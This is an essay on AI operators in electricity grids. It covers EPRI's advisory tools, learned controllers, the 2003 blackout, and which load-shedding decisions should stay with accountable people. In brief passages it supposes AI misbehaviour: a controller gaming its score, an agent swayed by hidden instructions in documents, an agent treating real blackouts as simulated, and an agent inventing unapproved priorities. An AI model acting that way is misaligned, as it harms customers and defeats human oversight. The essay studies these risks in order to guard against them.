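An AI system in a control room can give advice, prepare an action for a person to approve, or act by itself. The tools engineers were showing to utilities in 2026 did the first two. EPRI (2026), a research institute that works with electricity companies, demonstrated several at a public webinar in March.

One of them, called aLLarMa, uses a language model to answer questions about alarms. An operator can ask in plain English which voltage alarms are active, or which alarms keep switching on and off, and get a table and an explanation. The public version covers a single substation. EPRI has recently added basic suggestions about what to do. It keeps the grid data separate from the language model and says this design eliminates invented answers. The design should help prevent invented readings, but a suggestion can still be bad when every reading is correct.

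Raphson, a tool for planning engineers, is closer to supervised action. The engineer describes a study, the system proposes a scope of work, and once the engineer approves it, AI agents set up the simulations, fix simple problems and write a report. The agents record what worked so they can reuse it. EPRI was also experimenting with an agent for protection studies, whose tasks include checking how relays work together and updating their settings.

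EPRI also ran a competition, from November 2025 to March 2026, for AI models that use data from the Irish grid to predict which power plants should run. Ordinary optimisation software solves this problem slowly, so a good prediction could let planners examine many more scenarios. Utilities also use AI outside the control room. For example, PG&E has introduced software that helps inspectors spot damaged equipment in photographs.

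None of EPRI's tools opens a breaker. The British relays and Duke's rotation software are much simpler, but they operated far more independently than any of those tools.

An AI system can affect who loses power without operating a switch. If 200 alarms arrive at once and the software ranks them by the number of customers affected, a small rural substation will appear near the bottom of the screen. Relay settings matter even more, because they determine who loses power in the next emergency. An engineer who gets 500 proposed settings to approve will probably check that they isolate faults properly, but may never ask who lives on the feeders that would be disconnected first.

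How quickly power must be cut limits how people can supervise the decision. The relays in Britain had to act within a fraction of a second, so people could supervise them only when choosing their settings. At Duke's two utilities, 13 and 25 minutes passed between the first order and the first cut, which would have been long enough for a person to review a plan drawn up by an AI.

### Learned controllers

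Programmers write the rules in conventional control software. A learned controller gets its rules from training, in which a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until the controller's decisions resemble past ones or score highly in a simulator. Each method can produce priorities that nobody intended.

Suppose a utility trains a controller on ten years of its operators' decisions. Feeders A and B carry the same load, but the operators cut A nine times out of ten because the switch on B was unreliable. The utility replaced that switch last year, but the records don't include the reason for the cuts, so the controller will probably keep cutting A. An operator who had been there for those ten years could explain the habit and drop it, but someone would have to notice the pattern in the controller's decisions before correcting it.

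Training by score has a different weakness. Suppose the controller loses a point for every megawatt-hour it fails to supply and a small fraction of a point, c, for every time it operates a switch:

Score = −(megawatt-hours not supplied) − c × (switch operations)

The second term makes sense because switches wear out and sometimes fail. Now the controller has to cut 50 megawatts for four hours on feeders that carry 10 megawatts each.

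| Plan | Energy not supplied | Switch operations | Longest outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the same 5 feeders off | 200 MWh | 10 | 4 hours |
| Rotate every half hour among 40 feeders | 200 MWh | 80 | 30 minutes |

Both plans leave the same amount of energy unsupplied, so the first always scores higher, however small c is. A well-trained controller would therefore learn not to rotate outages, the same result that Duke's tool produced by accident.

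Conventional software with the same formula would make the same choice, but an engineer could find the formula in the code and add a penalty for long outages. Adding the same penalty to a learned controller's score would not guarantee that it avoids long outages, because training only makes the controller good at the situations it practised, and the score does not show what it will do in others. A utility can also print its list of critical feeders and correct a mistake on it, but nothing inside a learned controller corresponds to an entry on that list. To find out whether the controller protects a dialysis centre, the utility has to simulate many shortages and see how often the centre loses power.

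Conventional software isn't transparent either. Duke's tool failed in a way its programmers had not foreseen, but they could trace the failure to an update and write a patch. If a learned controller behaved strangely, its owner might only be able to retrain it and hope the new version had not developed some other problem.

### Rare days and simulated ones

EPRI considers grids a good subject for AI because the same operating conditions recur, which gives a model many examples to learn from. That is true of most days, but load shedding happens when conditions are unusual and the model has fewer examples.

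Duke's demand forecasts also rely on past data. On the morning of 23 December 2022, its models predicted a peak of 33,273 megawatts for the next morning. The South Carolina inquiry estimates that demand would have reached 36,543 megawatts without the cuts, almost 10% more. Other companies' forecasts were also badly wrong during that storm. Duke's models had no data from a similar cold spell so early in the winter. On 22 December, the company's meteorologists had written that they were worried the models would underestimate the combined effect of wind and cold. They were right, but Duke still did not line up enough extra supply.

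A language-model agent might do better here, because it could read the meteorologists' note. It could also handle instructions that no programmer had foreseen. When Entergy was ordered to cut load in Slidell in 2025, an agent with access to the maps could have pointed out in seconds that another company controlled the load there. On a freezing night, an agent could read that a school had become a shelter and keep its feeder on, even though the school wasn't on any critical list.

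The same flexibility makes such an agent easier to influence. A well-written email from a shopping centre might sway a language model, though it would have no effect on a conventional program. Someone could also hide instructions in a document that the agent reads. When an agent improvises a priority in an emergency, it makes a judgment about who should lose power that nobody has reviewed. Sparing the shelter was a good idea, but it meant that other customers had to lose power instead.

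A utility can't let a controller practise on real customers, so most of the controller's experience will come from simulated blackouts. Duke's case shows that a tool can pass in simulation and fail in use. An AI agent could also mistake a real blackout for a simulated one.

An AI agent trained on thousands of simulated blackouts, in which leaving a district without power for two days harmed nobody, might handle a real blackout the same way. Telling it that the blackout is real may not help much if the simulated ones were also described as real.

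Many utilities may also buy the same system. Duke's two utilities used the same tool, and it failed at both within an hour. Britain's Ofgem warned that small generators can have a major effect on the grid when many of them behave in unison. If 30 utilities in one region ran copies of one AI model, a bad update could stop rotation at all of them during the same cold spell. Human operators in 30 control rooms are unlikely to all make the same mistake on the same morning.

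### What finer and faster choices could gain

The case for using AI anyway is that the present methods are crude, and people get hurt because of it. Britain's relay scheme, for example, gives each feeder a fixed assignment, but a feeder with a lot of solar panels is a poor choice for the first stage at noon, when opening it hardly helps the grid, and a good choice after dark. Software could recalculate every hour which feeders would give the most relief and which serve a hospital, and adjust the relays before anything went wrong. The relays would still act in a fraction of a second, without any AI.

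Rotation could also improve. When Duke's tool failed, staff had to work through the circuits manually, and an outage could last an hour or more. A more capable system might have worked out a new schedule around the failed software, accounting for who had already been off longest. It could also have given customers a realistic reconnection time instead of the 30 to 60 minutes Duke announced.

In California, better predictions of fire risk could reduce outages without reducing fire safety. PG&E's staff already assess more than 1,000 circuits each day to decide where to turn on the fast settings. With a more precise model, PG&E could leave more of those circuits on the normal settings. PG&E is also installing sensors that locate faults more accurately, so crews have less line to check before they restore power.

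An AI system could do some of its most useful work without controlling anything. It could compare a utility's relay assignments with a map of hospitals and pumping stations, or simulate rotating outages at three times the usual size to find what fails. In South Australia, it would have had seven minutes to warn someone that the software was about to cut three times as much load as AEMO had ordered.

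## Which decisions should an AI operator leave to people?

An AI operator would be too slow to run a grid if it asked permission before every switching action, but if it never asked, it would eventually decide by itself who goes without power. Whether it should ask depends more on how much of the decision people have already made than on the size of the action. Cutting off 50,000 homes may be a routine step under a rule that a city council approved years ago, while nobody may have approved changing one number in a settings file.

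### Four kinds of act

Suppose a city's utility has a published rule for load shedding. The utility keeps the feeders that serve hospitals and water works on, and cuts the others in turn, starting with those that have gone longest without an outage. It reconnects each feeder after 30 minutes.

An AI operator could apply this rule by opening the feeder at the front of the queue. It could choose among options the rule leaves open, such as which feeder to open first when two last lost power on the same day. It could change the rule, perhaps by lengthening each turn to two hours or giving office districts more weight. Or it could face a situation the rule's writers had assumed would not arise, such as a cut too large to rotate.

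Four tests show how far the AI should act alone in each case.

| Kind of act | How much time is there? | Can someone undo it? | Has a legitimate body decided? | Can the losers contest it later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying a settled rule | Often seconds or minutes | Usually | Yes | Yes, by comparing the action with the rule |
| Choosing among options the rule leaves open | Usually minutes | Usually, and the next turn can make up for it | Only the limits | Yes, if the utility records the reason |
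| Changing the rule or its weights | Days or months | Yes, but it may already have affected several outages | No | Only if they find out about the change |
| Acting when the rule's assumptions have failed | Minutes to hours | Often not, because the outages tend to be long | Not for this situation | Yes, but without an agreed standard |

The time available for a decision lasts until waiting would do more harm than a hasty choice, which may be much longer than it feels in a control room full of alarms. An action that is easy to reverse can still have permanent effects, as when an operator opens a switch and someone dies of cold before it is closed again.

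A legitimate body is one that the affected people can influence, such as a council, a regulator or the elected board of a cooperative, and it has to have actually decided the question at hand. Ten years of habit among shift engineers doesn't count as such a decision, even if the controller was trained on their records. People can contest a decision only if they know someone made it, and a family that believes a fallen branch caused its outage will not complain about a weight in the software.

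The AI can act on its own when a legitimate body has already decided the matter, or when the rule leaves open a small choice whose effects the next rotation can even out. Otherwise it should ask people first if there is time. If there isn't, it should do whatever keeps the grid running and leaves people the most room to change course, and tell them at once.

### Why people should change the rules and handle their failures

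The argument for this has four premises, and none of them is beyond dispute.

Changing a rule, or replacing one that has failed, usually involves a distributional judgment, a choice about who gains and who loses rather than how much everyone gains or loses in total. This is one reason to leave such decisions to people. Some changes, though, are only corrections. If a hospital closed last year and its feeder is still on the list of those exempt from rotating outages, removing it just applies the existing rule to the facts. An AI operator could reasonably make such corrections against an official register, provided it reports them, since the other customers on that feeder will now be included in the outages.

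The next premise is that whoever makes a distributional judgment should have to answer for it. Residents can vote out a council or take a utility to its regulator, but they have no such power over an AI system. They didn't elect the shift engineer either, and leaving a hard choice to a tired engineer at 3 a.m. does little for democracy, although the engineer does answer to an employer and, through the employer, to a regulator. The premise therefore supports having an accountable body make the decision beforehand much more strongly than it supports a rule that any human may make it.

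A further premise is that utilities cannot yet check an AI system's priorities well enough to rely on them. Tom Alrich, who writes about grid cybersecurity, goes further in *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* (Energy Central, 2026), arguing that an AI agent should never control the high-voltage grid. Because nobody can read a large language model's rules, he argues, nobody can be certain that it won't invent an emergency and switch off a line. Other learned controllers have the same problem.

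Alrich wants 100% certainty, which human operators have never given any grid. Alrich also treats all control alike, though some of an AI's actions are much easier to check than others. If the AI tries to open feeder 12 when the published queue lists feeder 31 first, a very simple program can catch the mistake before the switch moves. But if the AI improvises a new order of priority in a crisis, there is nothing to compare it with. So the difficulty of auditing AI is a good reason not to let it invent priorities, but a weaker reason not to let it carry out a published list, because ordinary software can check its actions against the list.

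The last premise is that waiting for a person does less harm than a wrong decision by a machine. Whether that is true depends on the emergency. If a ten-minute delay adds a 1% chance of a collapse that would cut off 2 million homes, waiting cuts off an expected 20,000 homes. That is too much harm to accept for a more careful choice between cutting off one group of 5,000 homes and another.

### August 2003: when people were too slow

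The best evidence against relying on people to act in time is the blackout of 14 August 2003, the largest in North American history. It cut power to an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

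The blackout of August 14, 2003 began around Cleveland and Akron, in the Ohio utility FirstEnergy's territory. *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the official U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes how FirstEnergy's operators lost track of the state of their grid. Shortly after 2:14 p.m. the alarm software stalled. The operators did not know this, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m. three major lines failed after touching trees, and lower-voltage lines began to overload.

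The neighbouring utility AEP called FirstEnergy at 2:32 p.m. to ask about a line that had briefly tripped, and again at 3:19 to say that a technician had confirmed the trip. FirstEnergy's operator replied that there had been no alarms and so there was no problem. A nuclear plant called three times, with increasing urgency. At about 3:45 a shift supervisor told a manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but FirstEnergy never declared an emergency or deliberately cut load. At 4:05:57 the overloaded Sammis-Star line tripped, and the failure spread across the northeast.

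The task force's modelling showed that cutting 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped could have averted the wider blackout, which cut off 61,800 megawatts.

That figure relies on hindsight. Nobody in the control room knew which line would be decisive, and the amount they needed to cut was growing by the minute. They could also open few breakers remotely. FirstEnergy's shedding plan was for a general shortage, in which staff would go out and switch groups of customers off and on in rotation. As MRO's *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability (Part 2)* explains, operators can spread a supply shortage across a whole region. But only cuts in the right places relieve an overloaded line. So even an alert crew might not have managed to cut 1,500 megawatts in the 20 minutes after the supervisor's warning.

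An AI operator might well have done better. Most of FirstEnergy's system was still collecting accurate data and sending it to its neighbours, so software that read the data directly could have detected the lines going out of service. If it had relied on the stalled alarms, though, it would have had no more information than the staff.

But the case doesn't show that an AI should decide who loses power. FirstEnergy already had written procedures for overloads, which included cutting firm load. An AI operator could follow those without asking anyone, because they were settled rules. But the utility had no rule for where in Cleveland and Akron to cut, and it lacked the switches to do it.

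Both gaps could be filled in advance. NERC told FirstEnergy to develop the ability to shed 1,500 megawatts of load in the area within ten minutes of an instruction. The task force wanted the utility to share its plan with Ohio's regulator, which would at least have let a public body see the plan before anyone used it.

The task force also worried that operators hesitate to cut power because they fear lawsuits or retaliation. It recommended protecting anyone who sheds load under previously approved guidelines. A utility that runs an AI operator will want similar protection. If that protection covers only cuts that follow an approved rule, the utility has a strong reason to get the rule approved before an emergency and to prevent the AI from making cuts the rule doesn't cover.

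### Bias and political pressure

People who run grids can also be unfair in ways that software is not. A mayor can call the control room and ask it to restore power to a district. An engineer may hesitate to cut power to the street where a colleague lives. In Pakistan, the Sukkur utility blamed a government ministry for starting power cuts that the regulator later ruled illegal. An AI operator that followed the published queue would ignore such influences, which is an advantage.

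That advantage, however, would come more from the queue than from the AI. An AI operator free to rewrite the priorities could pick up bias from its training data, and its owner or maker could put pressure on it through an update that no outsider would see. It is better to let officials intervene only through a channel that keeps a record. If the mayor wants the district's power back, the AI can ask for the request in writing, show how many other homes would have to go off instead, and log both. This procedure would probably deter many such requests.

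### When approval becomes a formality

Asking a person to approve an AI's decision achieves nothing if the person always agrees. FirstEnergy's operators had a confirmed report from a neighbouring utility and still trusted a computer that showed no alarm. Psychologists call this overreliance automation bias, and people don't have to be especially gullible to show it. Alrich is happy for an AI to advise an authorised operator and regards anyone who would follow it blindly as naive, but the operators in Ohio were certified and were doing what had worked on every previous day.

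There is little direct evidence on how grid operators respond to AI advice. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) describe a way to measure trust and workload when operators in a simulated control room get help from a machine-learning assistant. They tried it in a pilot with one participant, which can show that the method works but not how often experienced staff would accept a bad recommendation.

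People may also become less able to supervise an AI operator over time. A working group of CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, warned in 2024 that reducing human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect operations, according to CIGRE's summary of the findings. If the AI handles every ordinary shortage, its human supervisors will take over only in the worst ones, with very little practice. FirstEnergy's staff also lacked practice, having never been through a major disturbance or trained for one on a simulator.

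Training may help. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, are developing a 12-hour course in critical thinking for operators, along with lessons on how AI tools fail. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, describes recording which displays an operator opens after a simulated fault and comparing them with the best sequence. One of the scores is:

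Content accuracy = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of steps in the best sequence that the operator took, FP the number of unnecessary steps it took, and FN the number of steps it missed. If the best sequence has five steps and the operator takes three of them plus one unnecessary step, the score is 3 / (3 + 1 + 2), or 50%.

A utility could use the same records to check whether operators review the plans they approve. An operator who approves a plan without opening a single display has not reviewed it. A harder test would be to slip flawed plans into the utility's drills. If staff approve all 400 of an AI's plans in a year, either the plans were all good or nobody was reading them. If staff catch only 12 of 20 flawed plans in drills, the utility can estimate that they miss about 40% of the mistakes.

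An AI operator should also ask rarely, so that people have time to consider each question. A person who has two minutes to approve a list of 200 feeders has 0.6 seconds for each. If ordinary software checks the 197 that simply follow the queue, the person can spend the two minutes on the other three. The operator should put each question in a form that someone can answer, such as "Should the shelter on Mill Road stay on, if 1,400 other homes wait an extra half hour?"

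### Deciding in public and letting the machine execute

Most of these difficulties shrink if a council or regulator sets the priorities before an emergency and the AI only carries them out. People then have months to think, residents can object before anyone loses power, and no one has to wake an official in the middle of the night. This should be the normal arrangement for load shedding.

Having people set the rules and an AI operator apply them can fail in several ways. Someone has to interpret the wording, such as whether a rule that protects hospitals also covers a dialysis clinic, or a school that became a shelter an hour ago. Well-organised groups are more likely to turn up at the hearing, so a chamber of commerce may win an exemption while people with oxygen machines at home never hear about the meeting. Facts also change after the vote, as they did in South Africa when richer households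 bought solar panels. It may also be unclear which body has the right to decide, as PJM found when it tried to put new data centres first in line for power cuts.

The number of possible situations is a more basic difficulty. For example, five things could each be true or false in an emergency: rotation is possible, the hospital's generator works, the temperature is below freezing, the water tanks are full, and the phones are working. These allow 32 combinations, of which a council might discuss five or six properly.

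A utility can still improve on a single list by stating what the rule assumes, so that the AI can recognise when an assumption fails. It can also choose a fallback for the most likely failures and name the person who decides the rest, along with a deputy and a telephone number. Fallbacks rest on assumptions too, so this reduces surprises but doesn't eliminate them.

### A relay trip

An under-frequency relay trips too quickly for the AI to ask anyone first, so the AI should not change the relay's settings during the event. Afterwards, it should keep the disconnected feeders off until the system operator allows them back on. In 2019, two British network companies reconnected feeders without waiting for that permission.

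The main decision is which feeders to put in the first stage. If a regulator has approved a rule for this, such as sparing hospitals and sharing the risk evenly among the rest, the AI can update the assignments within that rule as solar output changes. Moving all the office districts into the last stage would change the rule, so the AI can only propose it. The existing assignment stays in force until the regulator answers, which might take months.

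### Whom to keep off when rotation is impossible

In the Texas freeze of 2021, power cuts became so large that many utilities could no longer rotate them among customers. An AI operator in that situation would have hours to consult someone, but it could not postpone the cut, because the system operator's order would still apply and the grid might depend on it.

Suppose a utility has 60 feeders it can switch, each carrying 10 megawatts, and must keep 560 of those 600 megawatts off, so only four feeders can be on at any time. While the AI waits, it can at least rotate power among the feeders. With half-hour turns, each feeder gets half an hour of power every seven and a half hours, enough to charge phones and warm a room a little. Houses that have been without power for a long time draw much more than usual when it returns, because every heater starts at once. If they draw double, only two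 feeders can be on at a time, and each gets a turn every 15 hours.

This is still a miserable result, so the AI should ask the person with authority to change the protected list whether specific feeders on it could join the rotation. Suppose the list contains another 20 feeders of 10 megawatts each, and everything critical on them has a working generator. Adding them to the rotation would give every feeder about seven hours of power a day, before allowing for the surge, instead of just over one and a half. But the homes on those 20 feeders would lose power for most of the day, and a generator might fail. People should weigh those risks. The AI should find out which generators staff have tested and how much fuel each one has, and have the switching plan ready for either answer.

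If no one answers, the AI should keep the protected list as it is, go on sharing the four places, and try the next person on the call list. It should not treat the lack of an answer as permission to cut off a hospital.

### A data centre against a water pumping station

The choice between cutting power to a water pumping station and cutting it to a large data centre is often not a hard one. The pumping station might use 5 megawatts and the data centre 260, so switching off the pumps would free very little power. Most utilities already list water works as critical, and Texas requires a way to curtail new large data centres during load shedding. Where such rules exist and cover the site, the AI can apply them.

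Choosing between power for a data centre and power for a city's water pumps becomes difficult when the rules don't cover the particular facts. The data centre may run ambulance dispatch software, while the city's full water tanks could supply everyone for eight hours with the pumps off. Or a local fault may leave only enough line capacity for one of the two.

While it waits for a decision, the AI should keep the pumps running and tell the data centre to reduce its load, starting with work that can stop safely. If it is unsure, it should favour the water supply, because the harm there is harder to reverse. When pressure falls, dirty water can seep into the pipes, and residents may have to boil their drinking water for days. The AI should also ask the data centre what it cannot switch off and how long its generators will run, and ask the water utility how full its tanks are. Both have a reason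 to exaggerate, so the AI should trust readings from meters and tank gauges more than their answers.

A data centre may need 30 minutes to shut down, and some homes might lose power in the meantime under the usual order of disconnection. The AI should show this to the person deciding, because otherwise waiting for the data centre could seem to have no downside.

### A crew for a large suburb or a small town

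After a storm, a utility has one crew free. The crew could repair a suburb's line in 5 hours and reconnect 3,000 customers, or repair a town's line in 2 hours and reconnect 900.

| Order | Suburb waits | Town waits | Customer-hours of outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb first | 5 hours | 7 hours | 21,300 |
| Town first | 7 hours | 2 hours | 22,800 |

If the utility's published rule is to minimise customer-hours, the AI sends the crew to the suburb. If the rule also has a tiebreaker for totals within 10% of each other, favouring whoever waited longest last time, the AI may send the crew to the town, since the totals here differ by only 7%. The AI is applying a rule in both cases, so it doesn't need to ask a person.

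The AI should ask a supervisor when it learns something that the rule doesn't account for, such as a care home in the town whose heating has failed. The crew should not sit idle in the meantime. If the drive to the suburb takes 40 minutes, the AI can send the crew at once, which gives the supervisor 40 minutes to redirect it. The choice gets much harder to undo once the crew has taken down the damaged wires, so the AI should make sure that the supervisor has seen the question before then. It can also look for a portable generator for the care home, which might make the question unnecessary.

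### The rules in force

North American standards give people broad authority to cut power. NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires transmission operators and balancing authorities to keep the grid reliable by acting themselves or instructing others to act. A local utility must obey such an instruction unless it physically can't or doing so would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements, and there is no exception for unfairness. An AI operator at a utility therefore could not delay a cut while it waited for a ruling on who should bear it.

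The same standard now covers some of what went wrong in Ohio. Transmission operators must make sure the state of their grid is assessed at least every 30 minutes, and must tell their reliability coordinator when monitoring equipment unexpectedly fails for that long. An AI could run such an assessment every minute without authority to operate any switches.

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires a certified operator at every desk that controls the high-voltage grid in real time. Uncertified staff may do the work only under that operator's direct supervision, and the certified operator keeps "ultimate responsibility". NERC seems to have written this with trainees in mind and does not mention AI, but a company probably could not leave such a desk to software alone. The standard applies to reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators, but not to companies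 that run only local distribution lines, even though those companies often choose which feeders to disconnect.

Federal standards set a few priorities. NERC's *Emergency Operations* (2026) requires a balancing authority's emergency plan to exclude gas facilities essential to the grid from voluntary curtailment schemes in extreme cold. This rule protects the overall electricity supply, but it doesn't specify whether an AI operator should let a suburb or a town lose power first.

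Alrich notes that NERC's cybersecurity standards contain nothing for or against AI. Alrich reads them as not covering a language model that only advises, because its output doesn't affect the grid within 15 minutes. That reading seems hard to defend if an operator approves each recommendation a few seconds after it appears. For now, grid companies mostly describe their use of AI as advisory. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), for example, describes machine learning as a way to give operators information and recommendations.

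The European Union's AI Act counts AI systems as high-risk if they are "intended to be used as safety components" in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity (text reproduced in Statewatch's *High-risk systems under the AI Act*). Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. The article specifically mentions automation bias.

Those duties do not apply to this category until 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The change took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

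They may not cover the decisions that matter most here, either. Under *Recital 55* of the Act, safety components directly protect the infrastructure, or people's health and safety and their property. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's analysis, calls the European Commission's draft guidelines a "narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once to count. An AI that disconnects a line before it overheats would probably qualify. The provider of an AI that chooses which feeders to disconnect could argue that the cut protects the grid no matter which customers lose power, and that its system only chooses those customers. Software that ranks repairs seems even less likely to qualify.

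Even for systems that qualify, the Act as adopted in 2024 excludes critical infrastructure from two protections. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that seriously affects them, and Article 27 requires some users of such systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. A household that lost power because of an AI operator's choice would have no right under Article 86 to find out why.

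### What would make deference real

A utility can do much of this without new law. The simplest safeguard is to let the AI operator read the file of priority weights but not edit it, so the utility doesn't have to rely on the AI's obedience. Any change would then need a signature from the council or regulator that approved the original, and the utility should publish both versions with the date of the change.

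The AI should also keep a log that an outsider can follow. For every feeder it opens, the log should give the rule it applied, the weights in force, the main alternative it rejected, who approved the action, if anyone did, and how long that person had the plan on screen. "Opened feeder 31, next in queue, last off on 9 January" is enough for a routine cut. A departure from the queue needs a fuller entry, written at the time, because an explanation that a language model composes weeks later may sound convincing without being the real reason.

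NERC already accepts operators' logs and voice recordings as evidence that they acted to keep the grid reliable, so utilities have many of the records needed for a review. But they often lack a count of who lost service. CPS Energy in San Antonio, for example, did not track outages by census tract. After each emergency, someone outside the utility should add up the hours lost in each district and compare them with what the published rule would have produced. If the rule allows two hours a day and one district lost power for nine, the utility should have to explain the seven extra hours.

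The reviewer should also look at cases where a person overruled the AI, or where the AI asked for a decision and nobody answered. Frequent overrides may mean that the rule is out of date. Unanswered questions mean that the utility has left the AI in charge without admitting it. The utility should either have someone on duty to answer or get a fallback approved before the next shortage. Residents need a way to give the reviewer evidence, and the council needs a deadline for responding. A district that lost more than its share could then be among the last to be cut off in the next emergency.
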